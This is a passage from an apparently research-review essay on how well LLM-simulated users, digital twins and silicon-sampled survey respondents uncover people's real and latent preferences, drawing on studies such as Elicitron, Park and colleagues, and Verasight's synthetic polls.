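The hand-written agents produced significantly more latent needs than the automatic ones, but did not differ significantly from the steered agents. Ataei and colleagues infer that a good steering prompt can save designers from having to write unusual users themselves. That may be right, but 20 agents in each set are too few to show that the two methods are equally good.

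All three averages were also higher than the average in Lin and Seepersad's interviews with real people. In their abstract, Ataei and colleagues describe this as identifying more latent needs than "conventional human interviews", but there are several reasons to doubt the comparison.

Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that a significance test is impossible here too, because Lin and Seepersad's figures on how much their campers varied are missing.

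The two studies also had different raters. Lin and Seepersad's team counted the needs from the human interviews in 2007, and the two Autodesk raters counted those from the simulated interviews. Although the Autodesk raters had just discussed the rule together, they disagreed about 45 of the 154 phrases that at least one of them marked as latent in the agreement check. Teams working 17 years apart without consulting each other could easily have disagreed more. If the Autodesk raters were slightly more generous about what counts as innovative, every simulated average would be higher. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed the original transcripts, so that the same raters could score both kinds of interview without knowing which was which.

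The biggest problem is the wording of the questions. Ataei and colleagues used the questions from the human study but changed them to draw out specific needs and insights. For each of the eleven topics, they asked the agent for its needs and "any innovative insights to address those needs". An innovative insight was one of the two things that made a need latent, so eleven of the twelve questions asked for what the raters would count. Real campers might also have scored higher if asked for innovations eleven times.

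The results hint that this mattered. When Saunders repeated Lin and Seepersad's tent study with a new group of students, darkness and oven mitts multiplied the number of latent needs by about 2.5. In Elicitron, the hand-written unusual users produced only 23% more than the automatic ones. The comparison is rough, because the automatic set already included an Arctic explorer and an extreme-weather researcher. But the simulated high school teacher had four needs, and should have had almost none if unusual conditions were the main source of the panel's ideas. Many of the needs probably came from the request for innovation, regardless of which user was being simulated.

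The agents probably also benefited from being able to keep answering. By the eleventh topic, a person may have nothing left to say about tents, while a model will write another fluent paragraph whenever it is asked. The averages also count each agent's suggestions separately, so if ten agents propose a self-erecting tent, the idea can count ten times. A designer would care more about the number of different ideas.

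The study is still convincing evidence that a model can cheaply produce ideas worth a look. The 60 agents produced about 590 suggestions that the raters considered latent. Ataei and colleagues put the cost at around $2.40, which is the price of the 80,000 or so tokens that the model wrote. That figure seems to leave out the text fed back into the model with each question, but the full cost would still hardly have covered one human interview. A designer could read the list in an afternoon, discard suggestions like the sloping floor and keep ones like the reachable zips.

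The Elicitron paper contains no evidence about whether campers have these needs, because nobody asked any campers. The researchers could have shown a sample of the suggestions to tent owners and counted how many they wanted, but they used only the raters' labels. They also plan user studies of whether Elicitron helps designers. Those would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether campers have the needs, because designers can find a list helpful even if their customers want nothing on it.

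The study also does not fully show that the panel raises particular needs by itself. The interviewer prompted for insights throughout, and the researchers did not report whether the same needs came up again in new runs or with different wording. A need that appears once in 590 suggestions may be a lucky guess or an accident of sampling.

### What later systems changed

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey of AI for software engineering, repeats the claim without its caveats. It credits Elicitron with "significantly expanding coverage beyond conventional human-centered elicitation" and describes Elicitron's agents as interacting with products, although they only imagined doing so. *The Use of Large Language Models in HCI* (Salminen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies are adopting simulated users even though many user researchers remain sceptical.

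The closest thing to a replication of Elicitron comes from a competing system. *iReDev* (2025) describes six agents, including an interviewer, an end user and a reviewer, that turn a one-line software request into a full specification. For comparison, *iReDev* ran Elicitron's public code on ten small projects, such as a currency converter and an online timer, with ten simulated users for each. Elicitron's lists of needs were more varied than those from a single prompt, with an average hull volume of 0.32 compared with 0.13. This supports the idea that interviewing several simulated people produces more variety than asking a model once. iReDev scored higher than both, at 0.47.

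But they measured only how varied the lists of needs were. The developers concede that high diversity "does not guarantee that truly relevant needs are captured". They also used a version of GPT-4-Turbo, so the comparison provides no evidence about newer models.

Other researchers tried to improve the imagined experience by giving the model something outside itself to respond to. In *UXAgent* (2025), simulated users test web designs, and in a later system called AgentA/B they try different versions of a page, according to *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025). If a page has no checkout button, the simulated shopper can fail to find one, whereas the model made up the size of the camper's zip. The approach suits software, including many AI products, but it can only reveal problems with a design that someone has already made. People who tried UXAgent valued its record of what the agents were "thinking"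 but found it too long and disorganised to analyse easily.

A more useful change is to interview real people as well. Teutloff (2025), in *Synthetic Founders*, asked 15 founders of early-stage start-ups about their hopes and fears for AI tools that test whether a business idea will sell. He then put similar questions to 35 simulated people, 30 founders and five investors, on a commercial platform that switches between GPT, Claude and Llama models. Both groups wanted proof that customers would commit money or effort, and distrusted tools that could not explain their conclusions. Only the real founders mentioned that early customers can become advocates and sometimes backers, while only the simulated ones warned that customers in a market with a history of failed products may resist a new one.

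That last worry may be a latent one that real founders share but did not think to mention, or the panel may have made it up. The interviews look identical in both cases, but Teutloff could have learned more by calling the 15 founders back and asking them. The panel was also more than twice as large as the human group and included investors, so it had more chances to raise something new. Sorting the themes took some judgement too. In describing his method, Teutloff lists AI's role as a "psychological buffer" among the themes that only simulated people raised, but in his results he lists it as a partial overlap, because one founder had called talking to customers intimidating.

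Leading questions remain a problem with newer models. Fang, Bazilinskyy and Martens (2026), in *Interviewing Silicon Experts*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to simulate seven experts on automated driving, including an accident investigator and a safety regulator. They asked what every driver must know about such a car and sorted the answers into 58 items. All seven experts said that drivers must know who is legally responsible, where the system is designed to work, and what else they may do while it drives. These were three of the interview's six themes, and one model wrote all seven sets of answers, though Fang and colleagues treat the agreement as a strength.

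The disagreements need similar caution. Only the inclusive designer pointed out that drivers must know whether they can reliably perceive the car's warnings. This is a good point that a panel without that designer might have missed. But the researchers had told the model to answer as a specialist in accessibility, so the idea came partly from their choice of expert. Fang and colleagues claim less than Ataei and colleagues did. They present the 58 items as material for human experts to rate, which is a sensible use.

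A current model would probably write better ideas for tents than GPT-4-Turbo did, but it is less clear that it would be better at predicting which ones people want. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, simulated 29 real tests of visual designs and found no significant improvement when they replaced GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.2. All three have ties to a company whose platform runs such tests with real people, so they have an interest in the answer. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) covers a setting closer to AI assistants. The researchers repeated an experiment on inferring writing preferences, with real people in place of the users GPT-4o had simulated. They got very different results, though they suspect that their own set-up widened the gap.

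Some recent work uses simulated users to test interviewers rather than to find out what people want. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) fixes a simulated user's unstated requirements in advance and then tests whether an interviewer can uncover them. *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) does something similar with scripted users who make vague complaints about a piece of software. The interviewer, also a language model, has to keep probing until it reaches a change a developer could make. For example, "the table isn't showing the right data" might become a request to add height and weight.

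Across 216 interviews with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the interviewer reached the scripted answer 81% of the time, although 99% of the interviews seemed to end naturally. In many of the failures, the interviewer had accepted a half-answer and stopped. Elicitron's tent interviews could not have revealed this weakness, because they used a fixed list of questions and had no hidden answer to find. LadderTeam's researchers can measure success only because they wrote the needs themselves, so a high score shows that a model interviews well, not what users need. Such an interviewer could be more useful with real people, and *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) already applies models to transcripts of real interviews.

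*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses a panel of 50 simulated participants to check a study before real people take part. The system examines their reasoning to see whether people from different backgrounds would understand a question the same way. It writes each participant's biography without any information about the study. Elicitron's model, by contrast, was told that it was inventing campers for a project about tents, which may have encouraged it to give them tent problems. A designer studying what people need from an AI assistant could guard against this by having the panel's biographies written before mentioning the assistant.

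## How closely simulated respondents match what people say

Nobody asked real campers about Elicitron's 590 suggestions, but researchers have often compared simulated respondents with real ones on ordinary survey questions. These comparisons test a simulated panel on stated preferences, so they show how far to trust its estimate of what share of people want something.

### Averages, groups and individuals

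A simulated panel can correctly predict the percentage of a whole population that gives an answer, the percentages for groups within it, or each person's own answer. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another.

Suppose a developer asks 100 people, half of them under 40, whether they want shorter answers from an assistant. Forty of the 50 younger people and 20 of the 50 older people say yes. The developer then makes a simulated copy of each person. The table shows three panels that might result. In panels A and B, the members of each age group who say yes are random, so the last column gives the average number of matches to expect.

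| | Under 40 who say yes, out of 50 | 40 and over who say yes, out of 50 | Total, out of 100 | People whose copy gives their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40 | 20 | 60 | |
| Panel A | 30 | 30 | 60 | 52 |
| Panel B | 40 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Panel C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 70 |

Panel A matches the total exactly, but it does not reproduce the difference between the age groups and does little better than chance on individuals. Panel B gets both age groups right but gets 40 individuals' answers wrong. Panel C gives everyone the majority answer for their age group, so it is the most accurate of the three on individuals, but its total is wrong and it turns a 40-point difference between the groups into a 100-point one.

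A developer choosing a default setting needs simulated answers to match people's answers in aggregate, while one building an assistant that adapts to each user needs them to match each person's.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, trace the use of simulated respondents to Argyle and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a model prompted with demographic descriptions could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. The online overview *synthetic respondents* credits Argyle and colleagues with the term "silicon sampling".

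### Two points off on Trump, thirteen on Venezuela

Simulated respondents still do best on averages, at least on some questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study for the polling company Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could. They took 1,000 adults from census records, with their real age, race, education, income and location. They added a likely party, ideology and past vote for each, using statistical models trained on about 15,000 real survey respondents. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each adult was to choose each answer to 16 political questions.

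| Question | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Democratic or Republican vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Federal deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Chance of voting for a third party | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

*Synthetic Sampling Report II* comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in simulated ones failing. But Morris and colleagues also report the results that favour simulation. The simulation's errors on Trump and Congress are about as large as those a second real poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance.

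The larger errors come from the model rather than from chance. Increasing the panel from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents only reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a real poll, more respondents bring the estimate closer to the truth, but more simulated respondents only bring it closer to the model's average answer, which can be wrong.

Morris and colleagues give two reasons why simulated answers match real ones much better on some questions. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval, and a model can learn from them. Views of Trump also closely follow a person's party, which the model already had. The two effects are hard to separate because the most polled questions were also the most partisan. The question on Venezuela was especially hard because the events happened after GPT-5.4's training. But the error was still 8.8 points on statehood for Washington,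 D.C., which is an old debate.

Subjects outside politics may be even harder to simulate. In an earlier Verasight study, GPT-5.2 simulated 2,000 people answering 52 questions on health care, education, technology and three other topics. Its average error was 14.5 points per response option.

Elections are a fairer test in one respect, because nobody can know the result beforehand. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the simulated data missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulated data did somewhat worse, but 14 races are too few to measure the difference well.

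Unlike approval of Trump, an unstated preference about AI is probably something pollsters haven't asked about, and it may have nothing to do with party. A panel's error in estimating it is therefore more likely to resemble the errors at the bottom of the table. If 58% of a panel want an assistant to flag its guesses, and that figure is 12.8 points too high, the true share is about 45%, short of a majority. Researchers couldn't detect this error without real answers to compare against, and if they had those, they would hardly need the panel.

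### Errors within groups

An accurate overall estimate can also hide large errors that cancel out. In Verasight's first study, which used GPT-4o-mini, the estimate of Trump's approval was about four points off, but the model wrongly predicted that roughly a fifth of the people who disapproved of him approved.

The same can happen with groups. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports on surveys of digital twins, simulated respondents each built from detailed data about one real person. Their answers gave poor estimates of public opinion and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look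 nearly universal.

Chen and colleagues measured that exaggeration. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B, the demographics of real people from an American survey and a survey of 63 countries. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but it explained up to 67% in the models' answers. Panel C's answers exaggerated the effect of age in the same way.

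Simulated respondents could mislead a developer who wants to know which users to build a feature for. Chen and colleagues simulated this kind of decision and found that a developer relying on the models would have picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. Some of the differences between simulated groups did not exist among real people. More capable models were no better, and some stereotyped more.

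The models were also poor at predicting individuals. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that gives each person the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the models at best matched the table. On the international ones, they were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the strongest simple method. These results apply only to models that receive demographics, but many researchers still build panels this way.

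Verasight's simulated poll erred in the opposite direction, making Democrats and Republicans too similar. It pulled both towards an even split, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, possibly because separate statistical models supplied each respondent's party, ideology and past vote. That could have produced Democrats with conservative views. Developers therefore can't fix every panel by shrinking the differences between groups, because some panels need those differences enlarged.

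### What a two-hour interview adds

The best results come from models that know far more about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) created digital twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later.

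In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used what each person had said in an interview to predict their answers to questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers withheld those answers from the model and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Matches with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
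| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographics was barely more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer, but the interview added nine points. The interview did not need to last two hours, since accuracy only fell to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

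The last row matters because people do not always agree with themselves. It would be unfair to expect a twin to predict an answer that its own person might change a fortnight later. Some researchers therefore calculate a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy ÷ person's own consistency

For the best twins in the table, this ratio is 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or 92%. Park and colleagues give both figures side by side in the main text of the current version of their study, but don't divide them there. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* that an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study gave 85%.

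Normalised accuracy, which divides a simulated respondent's accuracy by people's own consistency, makes weak predictions look better than they are. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%, without using any information about individuals. A stricter measure sets that baseline at 0% and people's own consistency at 100%. On this scale, the best simulated respondents score 67%, and those based on demographics score 5%.

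Normalised accuracy can exceed 100%. If someone says yes to a question on 80% of occasions, any two of their answers will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always says yes will match 80% of their answers, giving it a normalised accuracy of 118% (0.8 / 0.68).

Interviews also improved predictions of personality, raising the correlation between twins and people from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with interviews and surveys combined. They did not improve predictions of what people did in the money games, where players decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins based on demographics missed people's choices by an average of 0.27, and those with interviews and surveys missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28.

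Two-hour interviews helped the model predict what people would say, but not what they would choose when they had to give something up. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves, but not how that affects their behaviour under different incentives. This is a serious limitation for finding latent preferences, because later choices are some of the best evidence that a preference is real.

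The experiments, which measured how much a change in the situation affected people's responses, had more encouraging results. The twins exaggerated these effects, typically by a factor of 4.9, but largely got their relative sizes right, with a correlation of 0.92. A panel might therefore help a developer guess which of several changes to an assistant will matter most, though not how large each effect will be. This conclusion is tentative because there were only five experiments.

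### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on a wider range of tasks. They started with Americans who had each answered 500 questions on topics including personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. GPT-4.1 used these answers to simulate the same people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. The researchers registered their plans in advance. They designed some of the studies themselves, so the model could not have learned those results in training.

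The twins were about 75% accurate, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Park and colleagues counted a prediction on the General Social Survey as correct only if it matched the person's answer. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 4, the twin scores 67%. Under this rule, even random answers scored 63%, and twins based on demographics alone did about as well as twins based on all 500 answers.

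People in the same group had earlier scored 82% for consistency on a different set of tasks. Dividing the twins' accuracy by this figure gives a normalised accuracy of 92%, the same as for Park's best twins. But random answers would score 77% here and only 44% in Park's study, so these twins improved much less on random answers.

Peng and colleagues also measured correlation, which shows whether people who score higher than others have twins who score higher than other twins. It averaged only 0.2, but unlike accuracy, it improved when the model had more personal data, so the extra data helped the model tell people apart. For a question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full data, while accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%.

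A correlation of 0.2 is still useful. The twins reached it without any real person's answer to the new question, whereas a conventional statistical model would need answers from about 180 people to match it.

The simulated respondents were less useful for estimating averages. Their average response was typically off by about a third of the normal spread in people's answers. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of ten real people would be about as accurate, so a developer who wants to know how much users like a feature could learn about as much by asking ten users chosen at random.

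Park and colleagues retested five distortions that Peng, Toubia and colleagues had reported in digital twins:

| Distortion | Twins with little personal data | Twins with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality: answers resemble those of a generic respondent | 75% agreement with the generic respondent, 61% with the person | 64% with the generic respondent, 73% with the person |
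| Stereotyping: answers follow what demographics would suggest | 15.6 points closer to the stereotype than to the person | 3.6 points closer to the person |
| Uneven representation: accuracy depends on social group | 6.9-point gap by education | 2.7-point gap by education |
| Political lean | Very slightly liberal | Almost none |
| Too much rationality: choices in games earn more than people's do | Present | No improvement |

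In the middle column, the stereotyping row describes twins based on a short paragraph people wrote about themselves, and the other rows describe twins based on demographics.

Interviews and surveys reduced most of these problems but did not eliminate them. The twins' answers also remained less varied than people's. Their spread was 70% of the human spread when the twins were given demographics and 87% when they were given interviews and surveys, which suggests that people with unusual views are still the most likely to be missed.

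### Why the studies disagree

Having plenty of data about each person isn't enough to make digital twins work. Peng's twins had plenty, and Morris and colleagues found that extra information about respondents sometimes made their estimates worse.

Accuracy seems to depend on whether the data bear on the question. Park's participants talked about their lives and their views on society, then answered questions about religion, family and politics. Peng's participants took tests of personality and reasoning, and their simulated twins then predicted their views on subjects such as luxury goods and privacy. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because they already measure attitudes. The models may also explain some of the gap between the studies, since Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-4.1.

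The questions in Park's study were also more familiar. The General Social Survey has run since 1972, and language models have probably learned from many reports of its results. The models could not have memorised the participants' answers, which the researchers collected themselves, but they may have learned which opinions tend to go together. There is no comparable record of how people want an AI agent to report its mistakes.

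When some people's answers to a question are already known, a model can be trained on them to predict other people's answers. Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model this way for each question, and it reached 72.6% accuracy, about the same as the 72.8% Opus 5.5 reached with interviews and surveys. A smaller language model trained on such answers, along with people's interviews and surveys, reached 75.2%. Opus 5.5 was not given other participants' answers, which is an advantage for a developer with a new question, but Park's study shows this advantage only for questions of a familiar kind.

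How closely simulated respondents appear to match people also depends on the measure. Peng's twins were 75% accurate, yet their answers correlated only 0.2 with people's. A developer who reads either figure should find out what random answers, the most common answer and demographics alone would have scored.

### From stated answers to unstated ones

In Park's study, the interviews contained the answers to only about one in ten of the questions that the researchers scored. For about another four in ten, the interview gave the model a basis for inferring the answer. For example, if someone mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. A panel would have to make similar inferences to find unstated preferences, using what people have said to work out what else they would want.

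But the model only had to choose among the answers to questions the researchers had already written. A search for latent preferences starts without those questions or answers. None of these studies tested whether a twin would raise a subject unprompted that the person it simulates would then recognise as important. A twin could match that person's answers to every question in the General Social Survey and still fail to reveal a preference that nobody has thought to ask about.

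A panel that matches people poorly can still be useful. Suppose 90% of simulated respondents want an assistant to flag its guesses, but only 55% of people do. The estimate is far off, but a developer who had never considered flagging guesses now has something to test. A panel needs the right overall proportions to estimate how many people want a feature, but a useful suggestion can come from a single member.

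The errors still matter when the developer decides what to test first. A panel that exaggerates agreement could make a minor wish look universal, and one that exaggerates differences between groups could make a widely shared wish look like one that only older users have. The developer would be safer choosing suggestions by how much they would change the product and how easily real users could try them than by how many simulated respondents raised them.

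## What simulated samples lose: rare people, hidden views and lived reasons

Lead users are rare, so a simulated panel can closely match average opinion and still include nobody like them. To copy the human method, a model has to simulate unusual people as well as typical ones.

### The right percentages from the wrong people

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure of this called the respondent coverage gap. It treats each person as a point positioned by all of their answers. It then compares the distance from real people to the nearest simulated person with the distance from real people to the nearest other real person.

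Suppose six people rate, from 0 to 10, how much they want three features in an AI agent: a log of its decisions, a spending limit, and an alarm that wakes them if it gets stuck. Two of them leave agents working overnight and want all three, while the other four hardly care. A developer then simulates six people.

| Real people's ratings | Simulated people's ratings |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10, 0, 1 |
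| 9, 9, 9 | 9, 1, 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 9 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 10 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 9, 3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 2 |

Each feature gets the same six ratings from both groups, so charts of their results would look identical. But no simulated person wants all three features, and the developer would never learn that some real people do.

The distance between two people is the average difference between their ratings, divided by the length of the scale. The person who gave three 10s is 0.1 away from the person who gave three 9s. The nearest simulated person gave 3, 3 and 9, which differ from three 10s by 7, 7 and 1. The average difference is 5, so the distance is 0.5. No other real person is that far from the simulated group, and every real person has a real neighbour 0.1 away, so the gap is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5.

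With larger samples, Kumagae and Kaneko use the 95th percentile instead of the largest distance, so that one very odd person cannot decide the result:

respondent coverage gap = D(real to simulated) ÷ D(real to real)

Here D is the distance within which 95% of real people have their nearest match. A score of 1 means the panel covers people as well as a second real sample would. The measure suits a search for lead users because it depends on the people who are hardest to match.

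Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on 100 questions from each of two American surveys, giving each simulated person a demographic description and up to three of their own earlier answers. For comparison, they created respondents without a language model. The simplest method drew each answer at random, in proportion to how often real people gave it and without regard to the respondent's other answers, much like the simulated group in the table above.

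| Source of the respondents | Gap on the values survey | Gap on the political survey |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random draws that keep the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent random draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| The six models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which had the advantage of using real people's answer shares, while the models had to estimate them. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers to match those shares, all six did better than independent draws but still worse than draws that keep the links between answers. Wrong percentages therefore explain part of the gap, and wrong combinations of answers explain much of the rest. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored very slightly better than independent draws on the political survey, but also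 did worse than the draws that keep the links.

Larger panels helped only a little. With 10,000 simulated people for each demographic group instead of 100, three of the models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the values survey. If the trend continued, they would need more than half a million simulated people per group to reach 1.

Some models produced mostly typical people and missed the unusual ones. On the political survey, others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. These invented combinations could mislead a developer looking for lead users, because a simulated person who resembles nobody real looks just like a rare person who does exist.

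These results are only indirect evidence about lead users of AI agents, because an unusual mix of views on religion and politics does not make someone a lead user. But a model that misses rare people on well-studied questions seems unlikely to do better on new ones.

### Why unusual people disappear

Researchers noticed early that simulated opinions vary too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play each of 7,530 Americans from a real election survey and rate that person's feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100. The averages were fairly close to the real ones, but the spread was often much smaller. One measure was how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other. Its standard deviation was 31.4 among real people and 16.1 among simulated ones. Someone using the simulated data to plan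 a study would conclude that they needed only 16 people to detect a change in this measure since 2012, rather than the 129 calculated from the real data. The difference is partly because the model also exaggerated the change.

More recently, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found the same problem. Its simulated samples kept only about 23% of the real spread of opinion, and their answers varied less than people's on every question. They came closest on homosexuality, a subject of open moral dispute in Singapore, where they kept about two thirds of the spread. Models may reproduce disagreement best on subjects people have argued about in public, so they may do worse on preferences people have never stated.

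Suchecki and Florès (2026) offer an explanation in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 Europeans from 28 countries, based on details such as each person's country and personal values. Among real people, these details explained 19% of the variation in answers to 15 attitude questions. In the models' answers, the same details accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation. The simulated answers were closer to the average for someone of that description than real people's answers were, but they correlated at less than 0.3 with the answers of the person described.

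The models gave the answer you would expect from a person with that description. Real people who share a description disagree with one another, and lead users are among those whose answers differ from the expected one. Two engineers of the same age, income and outlook may differ only in that one has started leaving agents to work overnight.

Running the prompt again does not solve this. Suchecki and Florès found that repeated runs added only 12% as much variation as real people show around the average for their description. The simulated answers also followed fewer independent patterns, about five compared with nearly ten among people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites similar findings, including one that models answer "too consistently" across questions. Such a panel is unlikely to include someone who loves new technology but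 refuses, perhaps for a good reason, to let an assistant remember anything.

Longer descriptions don't reliably solve the problem either. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models descriptions of 1,144 invented people with 26 attributes each, including hobbies, politics and physical appearance. On a personality questionnaire, most models' answers formed a few clusters near the human average, and "the tails stay empty". The models that followed their descriptions most faithfully exaggerated them, making the gap between people with high and low levels of a trait at least three times the size psychologists would call huge. One model gave very varied answers, but they covered only 6% of the human range. Most of the eight were small open models, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best current models may do better.

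### Groups as outsiders describe them

Designers looking for unstated needs among people with disabilities might hope to simulate those people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether models can stand in for them by comparing four models, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would.

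On questions about life in America and about politics, all four models' portrayals of people with impaired vision and of non-binary people tended to be closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the groups' own answers. When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". People with impaired vision form opinions on immigration for the same sorts of reasons as anyone else, and may not think of their eyesight at all.

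Wang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Online text rarely records who wrote it, and when it names a group, the writer is often an outsider. For example, a blind person reviewing a phone may never mention being blind, while a sighted journalist writing about blind users will mention blindness often. Prompting with a typical name instead of a label such as "Black woman" brought the answers closer to the group's own, but a difference remained. Because names do not reveal disability, there is no equivalent method for it.

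The models also made members of a group too alike. Simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, whereas real non-binary people also described using several sets of pronouns and disagreeing over who counts as non-binary. Training rewards a model for the most likely continuation, which favours common answers over rarer ones. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not restore the variety. GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as diverse in meaning as people's.

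These models were from 2023, and Wang and colleagues only predict that newer ones will have the same problem. But their explanation applies to any model that learns mainly from ordinary web text.

They also point out that researchers have simulated disability before, by blindfolding sighted people, and that the blindfolded participants do not behave as blind people do. This criticism also applies to the empathic lead user, but a designer in a blindfold at least encounters physical obstacles and can discover something that no one has written down.

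Wang and colleagues found that descriptions of random everyday details, such as owning a cat called George, usually produced more varied ideas than descriptions based on race, gender or disability. Developers who only want a wide range of suggestions can therefore get them from a panel without relying on demographic stereotypes.

### Plenty of praise and few dislikes

Kuric and colleagues simulated 29 studies that tested product designs. The original studies included 2,073 real people and 78 tasks, such as choosing between two versions of a screen. They came from UXtweak, a user-research company to which the three researchers have ties.

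GPT-4.1 picked the same favourite design as people did in 53% of tasks. The simulated choices were typically between two or three designs, so guessing would probably have been right about 40% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so in 65% of tasks, which means a developer who relied on it would still choose the wrong design about one time in three. The improvement could be real, but the researchers' other measures barely changed.

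The spread of choices depended on the prompt. In the main simulation, the model received a description of the whole audience and wrote answers for 20 people at a time. In another version, it answered separately as each person.

| | Evenness of choices (0 = all the same, 1 = evenly split) | Tasks where choices differed significantly from people's |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.86 | |
| Model simulating the whole audience | 0.93 | 44% |
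| Model simulating one person at a time | 0.28 | 91% |

When the model simulated the whole audience, its choices were more evenly spread than people's, so designs looked almost equally popular even when people had a clear favourite. When it simulated individuals, almost all of them agreed. Simulated panels can therefore show too much variety as well as too little, so a developer cannot correct one by assuming that real opinion is always more divided.

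The simulated reasons were also poor, even when the model had picked the right design. People pointed to specific differences, such as where an element sat on the page, or said how a design made them feel. The simulated reasons often contained praise for general qualities such as clarity, and sometimes for a button that was identical in every option. Some cited familiarity with designs "from other websites" without naming any. None included a dislike of all the options or an objection to sharing the personal information requested in a design.

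Missing dislikes are a serious loss, because many unstated preferences about AI are probably dislikes. A user may want an assistant to stop complimenting them, stop asking follow-up questions or leave their wording alone. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in musical taste. They simulated 9,249 Americans who had said which of 17 genres they liked. Real people liked 24% of the genres on average, while people simulated by three companies' models liked between 40% and 46%. About a quarter of real respondents liked gospel, compared with at least three quarters of simulated ones. These models date from early 2025, but a developer using any simulated panel would be wise to ask directly what each simulated person cannot stand, and to discount the panel's enthusiasm for new features.

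### Answers that sound respectable

A simulated panel can also miss views that people hide, because even a perfect copy of what they tell interviewers would reproduce their concealment. To reveal a hidden preference, the model would have to infer it from places where people speak more freely, such as anonymous forums, and then report it in an interview.

There is evidence that models lean towards answers that others would approve of. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) gives this tendency as the reason for many of the differences between simulated and real answers on sensitive subjects. It also cites research in which the tendency grew stronger when the model appeared to be under evaluation. A simulated student might therefore say they want an assistant to explain an essay topic, even though many real students would like it to write the essay.

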